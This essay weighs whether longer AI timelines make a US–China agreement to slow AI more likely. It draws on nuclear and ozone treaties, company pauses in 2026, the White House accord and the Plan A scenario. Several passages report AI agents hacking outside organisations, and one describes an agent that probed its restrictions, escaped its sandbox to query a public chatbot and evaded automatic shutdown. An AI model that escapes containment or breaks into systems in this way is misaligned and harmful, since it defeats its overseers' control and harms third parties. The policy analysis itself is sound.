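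A larger safety field would help too. Guest thought 20 to 30 people should work on an agreement if the field decided to push for one, which was a large share of those working on AI governance in 2023. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, to which many safety researchers belong, at 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large after eight years. But Taylor and MacAskill expect safety advocates to have less influence over the leading projects by then, because many now work at or with the front-running companies and would find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project or a Chinese one.

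More years also bring more changes of government. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, campaigned for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the United States had the will to overcome its allies' doubts only after John F. Kennedy replaced Dwight Eisenhower in 1961. The United Nations adopted Aiken's most ambitious resolution that year.

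A new government can just as easily be less willing than the old one, and an agreement needs several willing governments at the same time. Suppose each country independently has a 30 percent chance of a willing government in any four-year period. The chance that two countries are both willing is 9 percent in a given period and 38 percent at least once in 20 years. If the agreement needs three countries, the 20-year chance falls to 13 percent, and with four it is 4 percent. Two new nuclear-style rivals would therefore more than cancel the benefit of waiting, because four countries have a lower chance over 20 years than two have in a single four-year period. These estimates are too low if the same event alarms several governments at once, as Guest expects.

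People would also have longer to get used to AI before it became dangerous. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect this to help, because governments could use AI tools to make better decisions, although AI-generated misinformation might make it harder to agree on policy. But people also come to depend on a useful product. Industry began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in the 1930s. Richard Benedick, the chief American ozone negotiator, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that by the 1980s CFCs were in thousands of products and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on them. Executives from European companies sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of a French manufacturer, Atochem. Governments still signed a treaty, so commercial dependence makes agreement harder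 but doesn't always prevent it.

### More developers and a stronger China

In 2023 Sam Altman drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was safest, partly because "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination". He also expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Altman had a commercial interest in moving quickly, but the argument does not depend on his motives. At the time, a few Western companies led the field, and most of their leaders acknowledged the danger. Over a longer timeline, more companies might enter, and they might be less cautious.

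More developers make agreement harder even if each new one is as careful as the old ones. The developers in every pair have to trust each other, and the number of pairs rises from three with three developers to 45 with ten. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, extra teams also usually made disaster more likely. New competitors within a country hurt the prospects for a slowdown less than new competitors abroad, because a national law can bind every company in the country.

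China is the most important foreign competitor. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and expects the size of the gap to affect what states would sign. A leading state that is worried about the danger and far ahead can push for limits that end only when the risk has actually fallen, even if that is hard to verify. With a smaller lead, it would probably have to accept conditions for ending the limits that both sides can easily check.

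China could also become easier to bargain with as it catches up with the United States in AI. A treaty that froze an American lead would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the rest from acquiring any. China was one of the five but still called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out until 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Equal limits are easier to defend when both countries have similar capabilities. However, the United States would no longer have a lead that allowed it to slow down alone if negotiations failed.

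### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They ask under which of these people trying to improve the outcome could achieve the most. This differs from asking when states are most likely to agree, but many of the same conditions matter for both questions.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
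| Institutions | Much as today; no binding international agreement on transformative AI | A decade of experience with AI; better able to adopt stronger systems | Longer experience; AI deeply integrated into the economy |
| Takeoff | Fast and driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Risk of AI takeover | Highest | Lower | Probably lowest |
| Leading country | Very likely the United States | Probably the United States, possibly China | Either, with about equal chances |
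| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage (Taylor) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the United States does (Taylor) | 85% | 55% | 35% |

MacAskill estimates that the chance of the United States reaching AGI before China falls from 95 to 80 to 50 percent as AGI arrives later. He also expects the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country, to fall from 90 to 75 to 60 percent. On that view, losing the race would be less disastrous if AI arrived late, so holding back would be a little safer for both sides.

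If new ideas are hard to find, both AI's arrival and its takeoff would be slower. The note gives another reason to expect a slower takeoff on longer timelines. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the fastest route and probably the first that AI will automate, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on factories. In a slower takeoff, governments get more warning and can use trustworthy AI to help design a response.

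Longer timelines tend to mean a slower takeoff, but a long chip shortage that ended suddenly could produce a late, fast one. Taylor and MacAskill also mention that longer timelines could raise the risk of takeover, because today's models learn about human values from human writing and the methods that replace them might lack that advantage.

More years would make an agreement easier in some ways and harder in others. In the 2027 case, a single government could pass a law restraining nearly all the leading developers, but it would have little time to do so. In the 2045 case, governments would have better institutions and takeoff would probably be slower, but both powers would have to take part in a slowdown from the start.

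Taylor and MacAskill call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. In their appendix, both estimate that the future without an AI takeover goes best if automation arrives in 2035. Taylor puts its value 29 percent higher than if automation arrives in 2027, and MacAskill puts it 54 percent higher. They add that they could easily have ranked 2027 first on a different day, so the reasons behind their estimates are more useful than the percentages.

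### Campos's forecasts, four years on

In December 2022, Siméon Campos made similar forecasts in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, predicting how the world would differ depending on whether AGI arrived before or after 2030. None of these forecasts can be settled yet, but developments since then provide evidence about some of them.

| If AGI arrives | Forecast | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
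| Before 2030 | An organisation already trying to build it succeeds first | 85% | On course: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all existed in 2022 |
| Before 2030 | A few suppliers still control the production of compute | 60% | Open |
| Before 2030 | National policy has no strong positive effect | 70% | Open; the White House accord falls well short of Campos's standard |
| After 2030 | Some governments are in the race | 80% | Too early to judge |
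| After 2030 | More companies are in the race | 90% | Too early to judge |
| After 2030 | China is likelier to lead than before 2030 | 85% | China is still behind, by about seven months |
| After 2030 | More companies supply compute | 90% | Too early to judge |

The first forecast was right about the kind of organisation but less accurate about the names. Campos thought OpenAI or DeepMind was most likely to build AGI first, with one of the big technology companies next most likely, and did not mention Anthropic. Campos also gave China a 35 percent chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035. A seven-month gap in 2026 fits that estimate and much higher ones, since it does not show whether China will close the gap.

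Campos used "strong national policy" to mean something like forcing labs to isolate their best models from outside networks during training. Campos expected the American government to do this only with strong public support, and thought public opinion would probably take more than seven years to change enough. The White House accord was much weaker, but it came less than four years after the forecast. Governments may therefore begin to act sooner than Campos expected, even if strong measures take longer.

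Campos's advice shows that the arguments are evenly balanced. Campos was 65 percent confident that working with national governments is more promising if AGI comes after 2030, and 80 percent confident that large coordination efforts deserve more caution if it comes before. Both judgments support the view that long timelines make a coordinated slowdown more plausible. But Campos also forecasts more companies, governments and chip suppliers in the race after 2030, which would make an agreement harder to reach even though governments would have more time.

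### Three treaties

Past treaties give a rough test of whether time alone produces agreement. How long each took depends on where one starts counting.

| Treaty | From first step to signature | Later negotiations | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | 8 years from the first Soviet proposal | Almost 5 years from the start of formal talks; final text in 10 days | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 |
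| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Almost 10 years from the first Irish proposal | Almost 3 years from the first American draft | China's nuclear test, October 1964 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | About 6 years from the decision to draft an ozone convention | 9 months of formal talks | Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 |

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that the United States was certain to reject. A year earlier, the Castle Bravo test had caused the worst radiological disaster in American history, according to the Nuclear Museum. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that radioactive deposits were found in American wheat and milk in 1959. Years of public alarm put pressure on both governments but did not produce a treaty.

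Formal talks on a nuclear test ban had begun in 1958, after experts from several countries concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a full ban. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, describe how the talks then stalled because the United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. In September 1961 the United States and Britain proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which they could detect without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused.

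After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted to ease tensions, but they spent months arguing over how many inspections a full ban would need. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban that left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections, and negotiators agreed on the text in ten days. The crisis had not been enough to produce a full ban, which was hard to check, and a ban that was easy to check had failed before the crisis. The treaty came only when the two sides had both a recent shock and a rule they could verify from a distance.

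More time did little to bring about a full ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished a treaty in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban, and it has still not entered into force. The nuclear powers that signed the partial ban moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons. An AI agreement that covered only the largest and most visible training runs might be as quick to negotiate as the partial ban, but it could leave research on algorithms untouched.

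Time mattered more for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland made its first proposal in 1958, and in 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China's nuclear test in 1964 added to the concern. But the United States also had to abandon its plan for a shared nuclear force, which the Soviet Union opposed because it would have included West Germany. The two sides could not begin exchanging drafts until August 1965, when that plan was fading, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Serious drafting began in 1967, and a dispute with Western Europe over who would inspect its nuclear plants took about another year.

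The growing number of potential nuclear powers gave Washington and Moscow a shared reason to pursue the treaty, but it also meant that more governments had something to give up. Pakistan refused to sign because India did, and Argentina and Chile refused because Brazil did. The superpowers kept their own weapons and mainly restrained other countries. If AI spreads, the United States and China might find it easier to agree on keeping other countries out of the race than on slowing down themselves.

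The Montreal Protocol had the shortest formal talks, from December 1986 to September 1987, but they built on earlier work. Governments had decided in 1981 to draft a convention on the ozone layer, as the IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed to share information on CFCs and authorized the UN's environment programme to start negotiations on limits. British scientists reported the ozone hole two months later. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, governments could act so soon after that report because of the March agreement.

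Sources disagree about how much the shock of the ozone hole mattered. The IISD credits the discovery with spurring governments on. But Benedick recalled that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Firm proof that CFCs were responsible came only in March 1988, six months after the signing. Benedick gave more credit to a shared body of evidence assembled by about 150 researchers from several countries.

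Economic and legal arguments also helped the treaty in Washington. In May 1987 President Reagan's economic advisers estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20 percent would bring benefits about 100 times the costs, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The State Department warned that without a treaty, courts might force the United States to cut its own production while foreign competitors carried on. In June Reagan overruled the opponents in his cabinet. A credible threat of national rules gave American industry a reason to prefer international ones, and national limits on AI could have the same effect.

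Ease of checking had a clearer effect than time or shock on what nuclear rivals were willing to sign. Shock helped determine when they signed the test ban but was probably less important for the ozone treaty. Time mattered when people used it to settle a dispute or prepare for an agreement, but much of it passed in deadlock. Three successful treaties cannot prove a general rule, but they give little support to the idea that agreement becomes more likely just because time passes.

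### The calendar, the number of rivals and the speed of takeoff

If AI arrived ten years later than expected, but with the same developers and the same takeoff, governments would still have longer to complete steps that depend on one another, and engineers would have longer to develop inspection tools. There would also be more changes of government, a larger safety field and a public more familiar with AI. These advantages come from the extra time alone, but that time would also increase the industry's power to resist limits.

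The objections about new companies, chip suppliers and a stronger China concern the number of rivals and the balance between them. These objections tend to get stronger with time, but not at a fixed rate. If training a frontier model became so expensive that only three companies could afford it, the number of rivals might not grow for 20 years. If someone published a much cheaper method, dozens of developers could reach the frontier within a year or two.

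Whether governments will have time to respond to clear evidence depends mostly on the speed of takeoff. If the first automated engineer in the 2050 example were the warning that started Guest's clock, governments would have about 15 months, and the chance of signing in time would be about 0.1 percent. A slower takeoff that left five years would raise that chance to 28 percent, even if the automated engineer appeared in 2030. Whether people can feel enough urgency before such an event is a separate question.

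Years of preparation can shorten the final negotiations. Negotiators completed the Montreal Protocol in nine months and the text of the test ban in ten days because they had already spent years finding out what the other side would accept. A long timeline could give the United States and China the same opportunity, particularly to settle what inspectors may see, an issue that held up both nuclear treaties.

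## Whether time or urgency creates the will to slow down

Years of preparation help only if the people in power eventually want an agreement. According to the urgency hypothesis, people accept the sacrifices of slowing down only when the danger looks near, so a long timeline gives them time to prepare but no reason to slow down. For example, a president who restrained AI companies in 2026 would be blamed for any lost growth, but if the danger were 20 years away, most of the benefit would come under later presidents.

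Suppose governments become alarmed only when they expect critical capability within three years, and their forecast is right. They then have three years to negotiate, regardless of whether critical capability arrives in 2030 or 2060. Based on figures derived from Guest's estimates, the chance of signing an agreement in time is about 10 percent in both cases, but about 38 percent if something else alarms governments eight years before critical capability. The value of a long timeline therefore depends on whether governments are alarmed by an approaching date or by events that can happen long before it.

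The events of 2026 are the best test so far, because several companies changed their position on slowing down within a few months.

### The companies change their position

In the first months of the year, closer danger did not lead to more restraint. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January that alarm about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then given way to talk of opportunity, even though the danger was now much closer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

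In July employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

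The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause, and proposed no limit or date. Some doubted that pacing would work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people working on frontier AI wanted the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they wanted to use it.

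Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. After staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that its model Claude had broken into three organisations. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September over the danger. The Indian Express reports that Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

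*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote an hour later that Amodei was right. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work.

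None of them said how much slower the pace should be. thezvi writes that Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but the labs have since given them less. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeal was just an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season manoeuvre.

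### Trump, China and the White House accord

Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Later in September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon adds that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. His refusal is therefore consistent with the urgency hypothesis, which predicts restraint only from people who believe the danger is near.

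But it also points to a weakness in the hypothesis. When powerful AI looks closer, so does the prize for building it first. A leader who expects it within two years may fear it more but also be less willing to let a rival build it first. Whether urgency leads to restraint then depends on whether the fear grows faster than the desire to win. Trump's argument from the American lead is weaker than it sounds, because a large lead would also allow the United States to slow down without China overtaking it.

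China was also hostile, and Alberto reports that it dismissed Amodei's appeal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the appeal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given Beijing some reason to think so, since his plan called for talks with China while continuing to limit exports of American technology. He had also written that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead.

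Even so, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe, according to Condon. The agreement included a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

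Neither meeting produced a limit on the pace of development. The hotline could still help with a later agreement, because it lets both governments learn about the same failure at about the same time. That matters if shared alarm brings them to negotiate.

At home, Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, under which six companies agreed to the controls and audits described earlier. He called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

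Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Such an accord can prepare for stronger rules by getting companies used to inspection, but it can also give politicians a reason to think they have already dealt with the problem.

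The companies offered more detailed proposals on 30 November. Amodei suggested a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under pacing, regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wishes Amodei had said whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party, because his answer would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to pausing while others continue.

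On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by pre-training loss, a measure Kaplan soon disputed. In July the signatories had asked only for research into how to pace AI. Four months later the heads of two leading labs were proposing actual limits, though none was yet in force.

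### What the companies gave up

A company loses little by endorsing a slowdown if it keeps working at its usual speed. Giving up time or money is better evidence of what it believes, because a company that thought the danger imaginary would have less reason to do so. Four decisions in 2026 delayed work or a release.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks (July–August) | Time to secure its research environments and extend monitoring | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
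| OpenAI halts training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days (September) | An agent reached the internet, which its safety case had assumed was impossible | Product launches |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model fell short of its standard for safety and alignment | Work on later models |
| Anthropic delays its next pre-training run by at least six weeks (November–January) | Better security and alignment | Product releases and other research |

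OpenAI's September pause has the clearest cause. On 20 September an agent had to find obscure information without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it probed the restrictions, found a way around them and sent a public chatbot a test question about France, then 18 requests for help with the task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown did not work and that staff stopped the agent two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI first stopped the agent's training run, then extended the pause to its other work with its most capable models.

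OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. During the pause, teams of its own agents attacked the research environment and found previously unknown flaws, which staff fixed. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

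How much these pauses hurt OpenAI is uncertain. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the July hack cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is very little for a company that was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. The lost time probably hurt OpenAI more, since a rival could use those weeks to catch up.

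Amodei said Anthropic's delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that the company would extend it if safety progress was not good enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

There are reasons to discount it. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the October filing for its share offering. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the filing makes it more likely that the delay was real. But it also means that the company had decided on the delay before presenting it in November as an example of pacing.

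Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, which gives no sign that investors expected the six-week delay to hurt the company much. But the rise is poor evidence of the delay's effect, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The decisions of 2026 are evidence that companies will accept delays of days or weeks when their own safeguards fail or need work, but nobody has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose a lead.

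### Public support and pressure on Congress

Politicians also had reasons to act in September. Data centres were unpopular, doom scenarios had alarmed many people, and the midterm elections were 51 days away when Berkowitz described the mood. Members of Congress were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

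Most American adults accepted some delay in AI development more than a year before the companies did, when few people had seen an AI system escape its developers' control. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while about 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

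These figures make slowing down look easier than it is. The question was about rules that might slow AI as a side effect, not about what people would accept if China kept developing AI or their own jobs depended on it. People can also favour a policy without caring enough to vote on it. If opinion was already favourable in 2025, the alarm of 2026 may have mattered mainly by making the issue more important to voters and politicians. That would support a weaker form of the urgency hypothesis, in which people agree to restraint well in advance but demand it only when frightened.

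### Four explanations for the shift

Shorter timelines are one possible cause of the will to slow down. The first of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was that progress had been faster since about the summer. Before June, AI agents at OpenAI had worked fewer total hours than the research staff, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), a University of Cambridge paper put the share of Anthropic's AI research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision at 26 percent in August, up from 1 percent five months earlier. This explanation fits the July statement best, because the statement is about automated AI research and does not mention hacking.

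Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than forecasts do. The company halted work soon after its agents got past their restrictions, and it named those failures as the reason. Incidents probably also did more than forecasts to interest Congress, since a hacked company is easier to understand than a change in the rate of progress. Incidents were also the second of Amodei's reasons.

Better evidence from current models could explain why researchers came to see a slowdown as useful. Amodei argues that researchers can now study serious misbehaviour directly, and OpenAI's tests during its September pause were an example. This evidence is less likely to have moved politicians, who worry about a failure whether or not researchers can learn from it.

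Sceptics emphasise the commercial motives for calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei did so when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can lengthen the leader's lead, and new rules could be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

But this motive does not explain everything. Musk's and Hassabis's companies were behind, so a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would have made them wait longer to catch up. OpenAI put off its share offering and gave up a release it had planned for October. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. A sincere belief can also be profitable, so evidence of a commercial benefit does not show what caused the change.

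We can't tell from one episode which of these explanations is right, because the developments they cite all came from more capable agents. Within a few months, these agents sped up AI research, escaped from test environments, gave researchers failures to study and made the companies more valuable. If the September endorsements were about equally likely under each explanation, they are almost no evidence for one over another.

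In the months before July, the danger was already closer than in 2023, by Amodei's account, but the hacking incidents had not yet become public. Interest in the danger faded during those months, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. This suggests that a closer danger does not create the will to slow down by itself, but the evidence is weak because forecasts changed faster after the summer and Anthropic had other reasons to drop the promise.

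A better test would be a year in which timelines lengthened while serious incidents continued, or one in which timelines shortened without any incidents. If companies and governments became more willing to slow down even as timelines lengthened, long timelines would look more promising, because agents can cause alarming accidents many years before AI reaches critical capability. If willingness grew only when timelines shortened, most of the extra years would pass before anyone wanted an agreement.

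### If the predicted danger does not arrive

If critical capability is really 20 years away but many people in 2026 believe it is close, governments would have both a motive to slow down and plenty of time, which is the best combination for reaching an agreement. The agreement would be hard to sustain, because the warnings would seem less credible with each year that the capability failed to arrive.

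The more confident forecasters were in a failed prediction, the more trust they should lose. Suppose a senator gives equal credence to two forecasters. One puts the chance of a disaster within two years at 50 percent, and the other puts it at 5 percent. If two years pass without a disaster, the senator's credence in the more worried forecaster should fall from 50 to 34 percent. After two more quiet years at the same odds, it should fall to 22 percent. If that forecaster had instead put the chance at 90 percent, the senator's credence should fall below 10 percent after the first two years.

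Forecasters who state their uncertainty therefore risk less credibility, if their audience notices the uncertainty. In September 2026, Amodei said that rogue agents *could* take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like this happens by September 2027, he will not have been wrong, but opponents will probably say he was.

Skeptics already dismiss warnings about AI by pointing to earlier ones. According to Albergotti, Sacks thought in October 2025 that predictions of AI destroying humanity had proved wrong. Tech Trenches describes similar warnings going back to 2019 and says that only Anthropic's stock-market listing is new. A successful slowdown would make later warnings even less credible, because the disaster it prevented would look like a false alarm.

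Still, the record suggests that trust can recover. Less than a year after Sacks dismissed the warnings, a series of hacks had put AI safety back at the centre of American politics. Evidence about what a model has already done also stays true if timelines turn out to be long, so advocates who base their case on documented failures would lose less support in that event than those who base it on a predicted date.

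### Promises made before the danger is near

Governments and companies can also use the time before a danger appears to make commitments that require little of them until it does. In 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. According to Axios, it then slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

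Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was of the same kind, but the company dropped it before having to keep it, saying that rivals might not pause too. A company that makes such a promise alone can get out of it by rewriting its own policy, and it has the most reason to do so when it is about to have to pause.

A conditional promise between rivals would remove Anthropic's stated objection, because each would know that the others had to stop at the same point. States might sign one while the danger still looked distant, since it would restrict nothing at first. They would have to agree on a trigger that each could check in the others' data centres. Otherwise a government that no longer wanted to slow down could deny that anyone had reached the trigger.

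## How long a slowdown can be kept up

An agreement to slow AI development signed 20 years before the danger appears has to last those 20 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that treaties vary widely in how long they last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

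Suppose states want limits on AI to stay in force until five years after critical capability would otherwise have arrived, and that the agreement, once signed, has the same chance of breaking down each year. The table combines an invented breakdown rate with the signing times based on Guest's estimates. It covers only talks that would eventually succeed.

| Talks begin before critical capability | Signed in time | Signed and still in force, 2% breakdown a year | Signed and still in force, 5% a year |
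|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| 5 years | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| 8 years | 95% | 79% | 60% |
| 15 years | Almost 100% | 73% | 45% |
| 25 years | Almost 100% | 60% | 27% |

Governments that start negotiating three years before critical capability arrives usually fail to sign an agreement in time. Those that start 25 years before sign easily, but at a 5 percent breakdown rate the agreement usually collapses too soon. The best time to start is about eight years before, but governments can't aim for that if they don't know when critical capability will arrive. An early agreement could still be useful after it collapsed, because experienced inspectors and a tested text would make the next one quicker to negotiate.

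### What inspectors can check

Most proposals for checking an agreement focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it to train frontier models. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Checking locations remotely would require special mechanisms on the chips.

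Counting chips does not show whether a company is using them to serve customers with an existing model, which most proposals allow, or to train a stronger one. Alexander reports that equipment to monitor this inside data centres would take one or two years to develop. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to commission a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification, which suggests that the tools are not ready.

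*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also warns that inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's compliance may learn its secrets. It adds that a country cannot easily prove it has no secret project, whereas it can prove it has trained a model by showing the model.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a year-by-year scenario, in July 2026. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

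In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, declare their chips and temporarily stop all new training. In the early 2030s they resume training under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 they pause AI capabilities at the level of top human experts. AI systems confined to secure data centres then spend five years on alignment research, and the two countries restart development in 2040.

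Each country would send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. The authors estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. Rodriguez and Cox say the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

Frontier companies would also have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders run experiments on their models, without releasing the weights. A METR employee who writes for Planned Obsolescence thinks this would make rules much easier to enforce. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group of its staff could see all the answers. If the research were open, scientists at rival companies could spot violations. But the employee calls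 such openness "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets.

The penalty for breaking the deal is the loss of data centres. America would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly seize or destroy them. The proposal's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

*AI 2040 Plan A* gives several reasons for not stopping AI development completely. It expects any treaty to collapse eventually, perhaps in worse political conditions than today's. It also assumes that China may hide 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's view that even a well-run full stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Still, the plan treats a full stop as a serious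 alternative, and would prefer it if the deal seemed likely to be stable and stronger AI seemed unlikely to help much with safety.

### Objections to Plan A

Tom Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that compute would keep growing while the deal held back software, increasing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year might take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

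A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take time however much compute is available. If an experiment must run for a week before it gives a result, more chips will not shorten it. That makes a one-day takeoff hard to believe, but even a takeoff of a few months would leave governments little time to react.

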